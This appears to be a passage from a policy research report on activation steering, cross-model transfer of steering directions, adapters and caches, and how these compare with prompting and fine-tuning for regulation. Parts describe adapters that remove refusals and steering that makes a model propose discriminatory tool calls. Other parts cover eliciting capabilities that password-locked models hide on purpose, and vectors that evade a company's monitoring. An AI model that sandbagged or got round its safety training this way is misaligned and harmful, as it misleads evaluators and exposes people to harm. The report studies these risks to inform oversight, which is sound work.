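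The stronger donor model helped less. Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade-8B, a specialised mathematics model, scored 80.1% on AGIEval Math, and its direction raised Qwen3-4B's score from 52.3% to at most 56.1%. The general-purpose Qwen3-14B scored only 67.8%, but its direction raised Qwen3-4B's score to 58.9%. If the direction transferred the donor's ability, the stronger donor should have helped more.

This is fairly reassuring about the risk of weak models inheriting the abilities of strong ones. The more realistic concern is that someone uses a small open-weight model to find a direction that brings out a hidden ability in a large one. The large model is more likely to be above a compute threshold already, so the rules may well cover it, and the main problem is testing for the hidden ability.

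### Reusing a trained adapter

An UNLOCK direction is the same for every question. Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Command-V*, transfer something more flexible, an adapter. This is a small trained module that reads an activation and computes a change to it:

Δ(h) = W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

Here W₁ and W₂ are thin matrices and b is a constant vector. Training happens once, on the donor. To reuse the adapter elsewhere, Wang and colleagues run donor and recipient on the same 1,030 general prompts and record the last token's activations at each layer, which they call an activation profile. Least squares on the two profiles then gives a matrix C_RD that converts the recipient's activations into the donor's space and another, C_DR, that converts them back. The edit is

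h' = h + C_DR(Δ(C_RD(h)))

The software translates the recipient's activation, uses the donor's adapter to compute a change, and translates the change back. It does this once per answer, at about half the layers, on the end of the prompt.

The donor doesn't have to run, so someone with a 3-billion-parameter model can use an adapter made for an 8-billion-parameter one without downloading the larger model. Computing the matrices took about six seconds on a laptop. For that pair of models, they contain 353 million numbers, far more than a steering vector, so the capacity bound for a single vector doesn't apply. However, the matrices only translate between the models, and the behaviour comes from an adapter less than 0.04% of the donor's size.

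For reasoning, Wang and colleagues trained donor adapters on 2,000 mathematics examples and tested recipients on two sets of reasoning problems. The largest improvement was 50%, for Qwen2.5-3B on multistep arithmetic, and some transferred adapters did about as well as training the recipient directly. As with UNLOCK, the baseline was artificially low. The prompt asked for a short answer in a fixed data format, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that scores would have been much higher without that requirement. The edit also damaged some outputs, with up to 28.8% of responses breaking the format and some models switching language or producing nothing useful.

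They also tried to transfer knowledge, which comes closer to adding an absent capability. They trained adapters on a commonsense dataset and on a set of fictional facts. The donors improved modestly and the recipients barely, if at all. This is what the theory predicts, but it is weak evidence because the donors themselves learned so little.

Refusal transferred much more easily. Before the edit, most of the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 10% of harmful requests. With an adapter trained on Qwen2.5-7B to stop refusals, other models gave harmful answers to 41% of requests on average in one test set, and Qwen2.5-1.5B to 81%. None of the adapters worked on Gemma-2-2B. An adapter that strengthened refusal also transferred well. It cut the success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 36.9% to 20.4%, while training that model directly cut it only to 28.6%.

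### Behaviours in larger models

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a linear map between two models' unembedding vectors for 100,000 tokens, without recording any activations. They used the map to steer Llama 3 8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B versions, and measured the effect with multiple-choice tests of traits such as flattery and survival instinct. The method relies on the two models sharing a vocabulary and having similarly arranged token vectors. As in most work on moving steering vectors, the tests covered behaviours and not skills.

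In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used recipient models of up to 70 billion parameters. Their setting was closer to how people now use models, because the models could call tools, proposing actions for other software to carry out. In one scenario, an employer asks the model to exclude job candidates who went to public school or live in low-income neighbourhoods. Ministral-3-14B refused. After it was edited with a direction from Ministral-3-8B, it proposed a tool call that would have filtered the candidates.

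To find the direction, Bonás and colleagues sampled four responses to each prompt and let z be the fraction that contained a harmful call. The direction is the average of (z − mean z) × h, where h is the activation just before the model responds, so prompts with above-average z get positive weight and those with below-average z get negative weight. They fitted the map between models on harmless prompts only. The table shows how much the edits raised the rate of harmful calls, in percentage points, when the system instructions told the model to refuse.

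| Recipient | Donor | Transferred direction | Recipient's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | +76.0 | +0.9 |
| Ministral-3-14B | Ministral-3-8B | +3.6 | +7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | +27.5 | +76.8 |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because Bonás and colleagues chose the strength of each edit separately. For Llama, they applied its own direction at twice the strength of the transferred one. A control experiment casts more doubt on the Llama result. When they shuffled the labels, so that the direction no longer reflected which prompts had led to harmful calls, the rate rose by 46.5 points, more than with the real transferred direction. Random directions changed the rate by at most 1.6 points. The increase may therefore have come more from pushing along a direction typical of these prompts than from anything specific to harmful behaviour. The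 scoring is also uncertain, because two of the AI judges disagreed on 59% of the 952 Llama responses in an audit.

On ordinary tool-use tasks, the edits changed scores by −2.8 to +1.2 points. The recipient models could already make the harmful calls, and the edit got them to do so. This is still a serious safety problem, especially since a direction from a model that runs on a home computer worked on one nearly nine times larger. But making the edit requires access to the larger model's activations, to fit the map and to choose the edit's strength.

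### A good translation that did not help

Zhang and Xin tried to use a small model's activations to help a larger one answer a particular question, rather than just shift its behavior in general. The donor was Pythia-160M and the recipient was Pythia-410M, two open research models with the same tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens). Both read the same passage and a question that required combining facts from it. Zhang and Xin used a linear map to translate the donor's activations at one layer, about two thirds of the way up, and inserted the result at the same relative depth in the recipient.

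| What the recipient received | Outputs containing the correct answer |
|---|---|
| No edit | 8.8% |
| Notes in words from the donor, in place of the passage | 8.3% |
| Translated activations, added at strength 0.01 | 9.3% |
| A blend with 30% translated activations | 4.9% |
| Translated activations only | 0.3% |
| Translated activations only, at the correct length | 0.8% |
| Translated activations from a different question | 0.5% |
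| Its own activations, put back unchanged | 8.8% |
| Random vectors of the correct length | 0.0% |

Adding activations produced a small gain, but its 95% interval, −0.4 to +1.3 points, includes zero. Replacing the recipient model's activations ruined its answers. Putting its own activations back did not change its answers, so the editing software did not cause the damage.

The translation failed despite a high cosine similarity of about 0.97. One reason is that Zhang and Xin had fitted the map to activations scaled to length 1, so the translated vectors had an average length of 0.85, while the recipient's own averaged 68.7. Correcting the length raised the score only from 0.3% to 0.8%.

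The remaining error was in the direction. A similarity of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of about 13 degrees, or an error of roughly 23% of the vector's length. That may be larger than the difference between one question's vector and another's. Activations for different questions have much in common, such as position in the text and general style, and a map can score well by getting those right. Vectors from the wrong question did about as badly as vectors from the right one, so there is little sign that the translation preserved the useful details. Zhang and Xin suggest training future translations on whether the recipient can use the result, instead of on similarity alone.

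This result is consistent with UNLOCK's successes. A direction averaged over many questions only has to be roughly right to make a model reason step by step, while Zhang and Xin's activations had to carry the details of one problem.

Zhang and Xin's setup also made success unlikely. Their recipient had already read the whole passage, and the donor was smaller and probably less able, so it had little to contribute. Ramesh and Li, by contrast, gave the donor a fact that was missing from the recipient's prompt. Zhang and Xin's recipient was also very weak, with a baseline below 10%, and an addition at a strength of 0.01 could hardly have helped or hurt it much. They say their result covers one pair of models, one task and one layer.

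### Live donors that share a cache

Other researchers run the donor alongside the recipient and transfer more of the donor's internal state. For every token a transformer reads, the attention calculation at each layer produces two vectors, a key and a value. The model uses the key to calculate how relevant the token is to later tokens, and the value to pass information from it to them. Software stores both in a key-value cache to avoid computing them again.

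*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) describes the general method for passing a cache between models. The donor reads a text and builds a cache, a learned function converts the cache into the recipient's format, and the recipient uses the converted cache while answering its own question. Two copies of the same model can share a cache directly, but different models generally need the conversion.

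The results are better than Zhang and Xin's. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) reports higher scores than when the models exchange text, with better efficiency. In *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026), the two models hold different pieces of the evidence for a question. A trained translator achieved the best overall score across 45 combinations of datasets and models, and was 6.8 times faster than exchanging text. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) reports gains with no trained translator at all. Its method, CacheFuse, takes a weighted average of the two caches:

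K = (1 − λ)K_recipient + λK_donor

and does the same for the values. This helped in both directions between larger and smaller models, and the result sometimes beat both models in the pair. But it requires caches of the same dimensions, and the experiments used only Qwen3 models with a common tokenizer.

These experiments are the clearest cases of an activation edit giving a model something it lacked, because the missing evidence came from the donor model. For regulation, though, the natural comparison is with passing text, since anyone who can run the donor can usually copy its answer into the recipient's prompt. Sharing caches is faster and somewhat more accurate than copying text, which matters commercially, but it doesn't give people access to a strong model they couldn't otherwise use.

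A donor could also process a fixed reference text once and save the cache, which the recipient could then use without running the donor again. But pasting the text into the recipient's prompt would probably achieve much the same.

### Transplants that change the weights

Some researchers use activations to decide which weights to copy from one model to another. This involves no training but changes the weights file, so it would escape a rule based on training compute but might trigger one based on modified weights. The two models must have matching architectures.

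In *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to restore science skills to Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which does worse than the general Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct outside mathematics. They ran both models on science questions in nine languages and found the channels (single outputs of a weight matrix) where activations differed most. They then moved the weights behind those channels 40% of the way towards the general model's values. This changed 4.73% of the parameters and raised the average science score from 12.3% to 16.0%, while the general model scored 25.5%. Mathematics scores hardly changed. In a version with more channels and light fine-tuning, the science score reached 19.2%, compared with 16.7% for fine-tuning alone.

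The science questions come from GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing would score 25%. Even the donor scored about that, so the transplant may have restored the ability to give a usable answer in Telugu or Swahili more than any knowledge of science. In a second experiment, Jin and colleagues combined three Llama-2-13B models with different specialities. The merged model scored 34.2% on programming, close to the specialist's 36.6%, but simpler ways of merging weights reached 31% to 32%.

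Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (*Beyond Learning*, 2026) copied whole weight matrices between Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini, and between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B. They report "recovery" of up to 300% of the gap between the two Phi models. That figure comes from a 50-question test with answers cut off at 32 tokens, where the donor got four answers right and the recipient went from three to six. With a more reasonable limit of 512 tokens, the best transplant added two correct answers. Gains this small could easily be luck, since they tried five transplant sizes and report the best.

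### Sizes, tasks and gains

| Study | Donor → recipient | Task | Without → with transfer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | Qwen1.5, 14B → 7B | School mathematics | 9.2% → 56.0% | 64.4% with a better prompt |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | Qwen3, 4B → 14B | AGIEval Math | 61.1% → 71.3% | 75.6% for the post-trained donor |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | Qwen3, 14B → 4B | AGIEval Math | 52.3% → 58.9% | 75.6% for the recipient's post-trained version |
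| Bonás and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8B → 70B | Harmful tool calls | +27.5 points | +46.5 points with shuffled labels |
| Zhang and Xin | Pythia, 160M → 410M | Combining facts | 8.8% → 9.3% | Within the noise |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7B → 7B | Science in nine languages | 12.3% → 16.0% | 25% from guessing |
| Yoon and colleagues | Phi-3.5-mini → Phi-3-mini | 50 mathematics problems | 36% → 40% | Two more correct answers |

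None of these experiments tested whether a transferred edit makes a model better at finding software vulnerabilities, designing biological or chemical weapons, copying itself to other computers, or carrying out AI research. The tests with harmful requests measured whether models complied, not whether their help was useful. For fixed directions and adapters, the largest recipient model tested for skill had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that worry governments most.

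A more informative experiment would use a donor with dangerous knowledge and a recipient whose developers had removed that knowledge from its training data. Researchers would transfer a fixed direction or adapter, switch the donor off, and test whether the recipient could do something that no prompt had made it do before the transfer.

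## Tests of activation edits against prompting and fine-tuning

In the UNLOCK experiments on school mathematics, prompting a model to reason step by step usually raised its score more than the transferred direction did. If prompts generally work better than activation edits, a rule that misses the edits leaves out little, because anyone can get a larger gain by typing a prompt. Since 2025, researchers have compared edits with prompting and fine-tuning on the same models and tasks. Most of these comparisons test how well each method controls what a model writes about, which is quite different from adding a capability. A few test whether a method can recover a model's hidden ability.

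### Working a concept into an answer

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tried to make two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to unrelated instructions. They used 500 concepts for each layer they tested, with 144 short training examples per concept. For the prompting method, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept. A judge model then gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (C), for addressing the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

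score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero, so an edit that produces fluent text about the bridge gets no credit if the text is unrelated to the question.

| Method | What it changes | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, by training | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | All weights | 0.676 |
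| LoRA | Weights, through thin matrices | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, by training | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | Activations | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | Activations | 0.165 |

Prompting scored higher overall mainly because of its results on the larger model. On Gemma-2-2B, prompting and LoReFT both scored about 0.71, while on Gemma-2-9B prompting rose to 1.07 and LoReFT only to 0.77. Larger models follow instructions better, which helps prompting more than it helps activation edits.

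Wu and colleagues classify LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it changes activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. If it counts as an activation edit, the best edit beat both methods that changed weights. The simple difference of averages, which needs only forward passes, did much worse than either of those two methods.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, think AxBench's results understate how well sparse autoencoders can steer models. When they chose and labelled the features more carefully, steering scored nearly as high as LoRA, though still below prompting. They also say prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train these models to follow prompts. That unfairness matters when evaluating steering scientifically, but not to someone who just wants a model to do something and will use whatever method works.

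### Edits that imitate a prompt

A prompt also changes a model's activations, and researchers can measure how. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran models with and without an added instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction made a large difference at some tokens and almost none at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard everywhere. They therefore trained an edit whose strength depends on the current activation h:

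h' = h + a · max(0, w·h + b) · v

Here v is the direction of the edit, a sets its overall strength, and w and b determine its strength at each token. Training adjusted v, w and b at every layer until the edited activations resembled the prompted ones.

This edit scored 0.871 on AxBench's smaller model, compared with 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 on the larger one, compared with 1.075. So edits can beat prompts, at least by AxBench's measure, although their lead was smaller on the larger model.

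Results were mixed on instructions about format, such as dividing an answer into sections. Gemma-2-9B followed 86% of these instructions when they were in the prompt, and 72% with the best edit alone. Some of the instructions specify a number, which an edit trained for "sections" in general cannot convey. Combining the prompt with one of the single-layer edits worked best, raising Gemma-2-9B to 93% and Mistral-7B from 62% to 86%, with some loss of coherence. Heyman and Vandeputte did not include fine-tuning in this comparison, and it might have added as much.

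*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the AxBench comparison with 23 methods and measured many more side effects, including lost knowledge, worse mathematics and social bias. The table gives some of the results for Gemma-2-2B. The first three columns show changes on the judge's 0-to-2 scale. The last shows the share of the overall improvement that remained when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English.

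| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 68% |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's edit | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 79% |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

Heyman and Vandeputte's edit expressed the concept most strongly in the answers, but it reduced their relevance more than four times as much as prompting did. Yang and colleagues found no activation edit, on either model, that expressed the concept better than prompting did without causing more side effects overall. Fine-tuning had the same problem.

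### Recovering an ability that a model hides

An activation edit might be more useful when a model sandbags, meaning that it does worse on a test than it could. Researchers study this with models they have deliberately made to sandbag. A password-locked model, for example, is trained to answer correctly only if the prompt contains a certain password. It still has the ability when the password is missing, so researchers know exactly how much performance an elicitation method should recover.

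*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) used models like these to compare prompting, steering and fine-tuning. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning both recovered hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered them for writing code. Adding steering vectors failed on both kinds of task, so *The Elicitation Game* recommended fine-tuning.

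Le and colleagues argue that this conclusion applies only to ordinary steering, which pushes an activation by a fixed amount. Their edit instead sets part of the activation to the value it has when the model answers honestly. They tested it with school science questions on 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The edit recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked performance, compared with 90% to 103% for fine-tuning. Edits along random directions recovered none of the gap. On models released with *The Elicitation Game*, the edit recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral-7B, but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B.

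Results for writing code were less consistent. The edit recovered at least 92% of the gap in three models specialised for programming, but 39% in a general-purpose model, where it also lowered performance when the password was present.

*The Elicitation Game* included "circuit-broken" models, which are harder to unlock because further training disrupts their internal processing whenever the password is missing. When Le and colleagues built their own version, the edit made performance slightly worse, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. On the circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, the edit seemed to recover 89% on multiple-choice questions, but the model's free text was often incoherent. Recovery was 35% when only coherent answers were counted, so a multiple-choice test can make an edit look much more useful than it is.

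Le and colleagues needed only two to five pairs of honest and sandbagged examples. The hard part is getting honest examples from a model that hides its abilities, and in these experiments they mostly came from using the password. Without the password, recovery fell to about 28%. A direction found with harmless school science questions still recovered around 90% of the gap on questions about hazardous knowledge. But directions did not carry over from one way of hiding abilities to another. One taken from models prompted to underperform recovered almost nothing in password-locked models.

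An activation edit that only matches fine-tuning has limited significance for training-based rules. Le and colleagues point out that their method can be misused only on open-weight models, which people can fine-tune anyway. As of November 2026, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes fine-tuning as the most widely used way to recover hidden abilities, and a strong one even with few demonstrations. The experiments also cannot show that an edit adds an ability the model lacks, because the abilities tested had been hidden on purpose.

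### One vector, many inputs

Average scores hide how much the effects of steering vary between questions and between models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, who tested steering vectors on Llama 2 7B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The same vector had very different effects on different questions, and on a significant share of them it pushed the model away from the intended behaviour. Part of the apparent effect came from the models' bias towards particular answer letters. The vectors generalised best to new instructions when the model already showed the behaviour without steering, which makes them least dependable for adding behaviour the model doesn't already show. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three steering methods on up to 36 models and found that results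 varied substantially between models.

Strengthening an edit helps only up to a point. In AxBench, stronger edits always made answers less relevant to the instruction. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that edits worked best overall at moderate strength and gave little reliable control over fine details at any strength.

Edits also have unintended effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. The effects were widespread and often asymmetric, so that steering towards A might increase B while steering towards B reduced A. Edits made for harmless purposes can also weaken a model's safety training, according to *Steering Externalities*.

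This unreliability limits misuse less when the user can check the answers. If a program can test whether code works, the user can run a model with an unreliable edit 20 times and keep the code that passes. Someone following a steered model's instructions in a chemistry laboratory has no such test, and a small loss in the model's general competence could ruin the result.

### Larger models

The evidence is mixed on whether edits get weaker as models grow. If they do, the gap in the rules may close for the models that governments worry about most, even if the rules stay the same.

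Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered three sizes of Llama 2 towards and away from refusing harmful requests. They describe the peak effect with the curve

y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions. This gives about 0.21 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.09 for 13 billion and 0.08 for 70 billion. The decline is clear, but a curve with three adjustable constants can pass through almost any three points, so the formula says little about other sizes. Ali and colleagues also left stronger vectors for future work, and the largest model may simply have needed a harder push.

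*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared two OLMo models across 16 combinations of method and dataset. The 7-billion-parameter model gave significantly better results in eight, the 32-billion-parameter model did in two, and six were inconclusive. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found the opposite trend among smaller models, classing five of 23 groups of concepts as steerable in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and nine in the 6.9-billion-parameter one. Le and colleagues' edit still recovered 94% of a hidden ability at 32 billion parameters. The simplest vectors seem likely to become less effective in larger models, but it is much less clear that better-designed edits do.

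Large models may also detect and correct errors that an edit causes in their answers. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards an irrelevant concept. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while the edit pushed it towards body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation while the edit was still active.

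With steering, Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of cases, and the four smaller models did so in under 1%. McKenzie and colleagues cannot tell whether size, architecture or training explains the difference. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised its rate to 14.8%. Restarting seems to be largely a reaction to the text already written, because an unsteered model also restarted fairly often when given an off-topic opening to continue. This explains less well why the steered model stayed on topic afterwards while the steering continued.

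Even Llama-3.3-70B did not correct the steering in about 96% of cases. The edits also worked against the task, but an edit that makes a model reason more carefully about a mathematics problem helps with the task, so the model may have nothing to correct.

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an essay on an online forum, extrapolates from such results to argue that an edit works only within a window of strengths. The model recovers from weaker edits, and its text becomes incoherent under stronger ones. As models become more capable, the window may narrow until it disappears. The essay tests this by asking Google's Gemma 3 models what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon) while steering them towards "owl". The smaller models gave the wrong answer at some strengths, but the larger ones became incoherent without first giving it.

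Several readers were unconvinced. One objected that the test used the crudest form of steering, and that larger models might only need vectors suited to their more complicated internal geometry. Another recommended editing more layers. A third had tested a different method, based on the structure of the weights, on Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters and had seen no clear limit. The author agreed that inserting a specific false fact is probably unusually hard, but replied that having one method that lasts is better than relying on a steady supply of better ones.

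The author worried that steering might fail safety researchers, who use it to stop models from recognising that they are being tested. Such a failure would be good news for people concerned about unregulated capability gains. But the owl test is only weak evidence that steering would fail, because making a model contradict something it knows well is quite different from bringing out an ability it already has.

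### Who would choose an edit

An activation edit is the best available way to obtain a capability mainly when prompting fails and fine-tuning is impractical. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* argues that a deceptive model may ignore an instruction to be honest but has less control over a direct change to its activations. Similarly, steering worked on the tamper-resistant model when prompts did not. Fine-tuning is impractical for someone whose computer can run a large model but lacks the memory to train it, or who has only five examples and no time. Adding an edit to a good prompt can also work better than the prompt alone.

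In most other situations, prompting or fine-tuning is a better choice than an activation edit. A cooperative model usually responds at least as well to a prompt, which takes no technical skill and, as *HyperSteer* (2025) notes, no access to the model's internals. Someone with the weights and some training examples can fine-tune the model, which takes only about a third more computation than training a vector.

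A method that performs worse than the alternatives can still matter if it is easier to share or conceal. A 10 KB vector file is easy to share, but a prompt is even smaller and LoRA files are not large either. Concealment is the more distinctive advantage, because a vector that the serving software adds leaves neither a changed weights file, as fine-tuning does, nor text that a filter can read, as a prompt does. This matters much more when an employee or an intruder edits a model that a company believes it is monitoring than on a private computer, where it matters little because nobody is checking.

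## Observed practice: who can edit activations, and how the gain compares with others

Most people use AI models by sending text to a company's servers and getting text back, so they cannot edit activations. Goedecke, in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, points out that only OpenAI can find or offer steering vectors for GPT-5.5, because customers don't have access to its weights or activations. Anyone who wants to edit activations needs a host that offers steering, an open-weight model on their own machines, or a job at the company that developed the model.

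### Hosts that offer steering

Until recently, the software that hosts use was an obstacle to editing activations. Ko and Chen (2026) explain in *vLLM Hook v0* that vLLM, a major open-source program for serving language models, does not let operators change a model's internal states, and they provide a plug-in that does. *EasySteer* (2025) presents another vLLM-based system, which ran 11.4 times as fast as an older steering library.

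*vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in released through the UK government's GitHub account, works on models with up to a trillion parameters. Its developers used it to read the activations of Kimi-K2.5, a model of that size, and check 371 samples for signs of lying. This took under five minutes on four machines with four Nvidia H100 chips each. Reading activations from every token made a 30-billion-parameter model only about 20% slower. The plug-in can also steer one request without affecting others in the same batch, so a host would have little trouble building a service that offers steering to individual customers.

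A few tools already let people use models with edited activations. Neuronpedia's *Steering* is the guide to a public website where a user picks a concept, sets its strength with a slider, and sees the edited and unedited models' answers side by side. Signed-in users can upload their own vectors as lists of numbers. The site allows 240 steering requests an hour, which is enough for experiments but not for a busy product. Lu (2026), in *Assistant Axis*, provides a demonstration on the same site, where visitors can chat with the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and with a version whose activations the software caps along one direction to keep it behaving like an assistant.

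Researchers can also get remote access to larger models. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* describes a US research service that lets them read and change the activations of open models, including Llama-3.1-405B. At two bytes per weight, that model takes up about 810 GB, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory.

The company Goodfire tried selling steering to businesses. Its November 2024 post, *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, recommended steering for adjusting a model's style or building characters, but told customers to fine-tune if they wanted to add new knowledge, because steering "doesn't introduce external information". Goodfire would have profited from claiming the opposite, so this is fairly good evidence that its customers were not getting new capabilities.

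Goodfire's *Our Approach to Safety* also lists the company's precautions against misuse. Goodfire removed concepts associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and filtered both users' inputs and the model's answers. Safety researchers could ask for access to the removed concepts. Removing concepts works when users choose from a menu. If they can upload vectors, as on Neuronpedia, a harmful vector is an unlabelled list of numbers, so the host has to rely more on checking the model's answers.

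By February 2026, Goodfire had withdrawn this service. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* presents the company's current product, Silico, a workspace where customers inspect and debug their own models. Silico costs businesses $1,000 per user per month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. One withdrawn product is weak evidence about demand, but it fits Goedecke's argument that most people have no reason to steer a model towards longer answers when they can ask for them.

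### Private computers and removed refusals

People who run open-weight models themselves can edit activations however they like. Goedecke describes DwarfStar 4, a program by antirez that runs a single open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and has steering built in. Goedecke thinks this model may be good enough to compete with the low end of the leading coding agents, which would make it one of the first models that are both worth steering and practical for many engineers to run. The first version of DwarfStar 4 came with little more than a steering vector that controls how wordy the answers are.

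Finding thousands of concepts in a model at once takes more equipment, because researchers have to collect activations from a great deal of text. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* discusses collecting them from 3 billion tokens in a trillion-parameter model, which would take about a year at 100 tokens per second. At the same speed, collecting activations for a simple steering vector from 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens each would take about 83 minutes. The difficulty of finding concepts in bulk therefore does little to stop someone who wants only one vector.

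Goedecke's readers mentioned stopping a model from refusing requests, a more consequential use than changing its wordiness. One of them said that people already make "uncensored" versions of open models this way. The people who make these versions often project the refusal direction out of the weight matrices. Antirez prefers to edit the activations at run time, because changing the weights can damage a model's abilities more and because a user can switch the edit on only when necessary.

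Alias Robotics' *Steering* advertises edits of this kind for offensive security work, with fewer refusals and higher scores on hacking tests. A higher score does not necessarily mean that the model has become more skilled. If a model refuses 20% of the tasks in a test and solves 90% of the rest, it scores 72%. If it stopped refusing and still solved 90% of the tasks it attempted, its score would rise to 90% without the model becoming more skilled. That improvement can still matter a lot to the victim of an attack.

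### A developer's own staff

A developer's staff can edit the activations of models that nobody else can download. Anthropic demonstrated this publicly in 2024 with Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model. The company had strengthened the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge in the model's activations, so the model kept bringing conversations back to the bridge.

Goedecke believes that large AI companies rarely steer the models they sell, since they can train a model to behave as they want, and that Anthropic studies steering mainly for interpretability and safety. This is an outsider's impression, and Goedecke asks readers at these companies to write in if they have tried to boost capabilities by steering and failed. The impression is plausible, though, because training a steering vector saves little computation compared with fine-tuning the weights, so a company that will serve a model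 to millions of people has little reason to accept a worse result.

| Setting | Who can edit activations | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted model | Only the host's staff | Customers can only send and receive text |
| Host that offers steering | Its users | The host's choice of models, its filters and its request limits |
| Open-weight model run privately | Whoever runs it | Hardware and skill |
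| Closed model inside its developer | Staff with access to the weights or the serving software | Company rules and monitoring |

The hosts that offer steering to the public mostly serve models that anyone can download. They save people the cost of the hardware and some of the work, but they don't let people steer the strongest closed models.

### Why incident reports would tell us little

None of these services comes with evidence that a model gained a new dangerous ability. Such a case would probably not appear in incident reports. A vector used on a private computer leaves no record anywhere else. The text produced with it has no distinguishing mark, so investigators who found a harmful document could not tell whether its author had edited activations, fine-tuned the model or written a clever prompt. A host could tell only if it kept a record of the vectors its customers used.

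Even if nobody had reported a case, that would therefore be weak evidence that nobody had done it. It would be stronger evidence that activation edits are not yet a common route to serious harm, because if they were, some of the people using them would get caught or boast about it.

### Measuring gains in training compute

Thresholds count training compute, so it helps to express other improvements in the same unit. The compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it. If a model trained with C FLOP performs, once enhanced, like an ordinary model trained with C′ FLOP, then

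compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

The studies of activation edits report test scores instead, but the UNLOCK experiments allow a rough estimate. Without an edit, the base versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B scored 52.3% and 61.1% on AGIEval Math. If Alibaba pre-trained both on the same amount of text, the larger one took about 3.5 times as much compute, so multiplying compute by 3.5 added 8.8 points. The best transferred direction raised the smaller model's score by 6.6 points, which gives

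3.5^(6.6 / 8.8) ≈ 2.6

The larger model gained 10.2 points, equivalent to using about 4.3 times as much training compute. It was trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold, but on this one benchmark the edit made it perform roughly like a model trained with 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly above the threshold.

This estimate is crude. It draws a curve through only two models, extends it beyond the larger one, and uses the best result for each. On the same benchmark, Gemma-3-12B gained at most 0.6 points from an edit. The estimate is mainly useful for comparing the edit with ordinary post-training, which raised the 4B model's score by 23.3 points. That gain corresponds to a factor of about 28 on the same curve, so the edit was a small improvement compared with what developers routinely achieve.

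The choice of baseline can reverse the result. UNLOCK's improvements on school mathematics would be very large compute-equivalent gains over the direct prompt, but most would be below 1 against a step-by-step prompt, meaning that the edit did worse than that prompt alone.

### Inference, systems and assets

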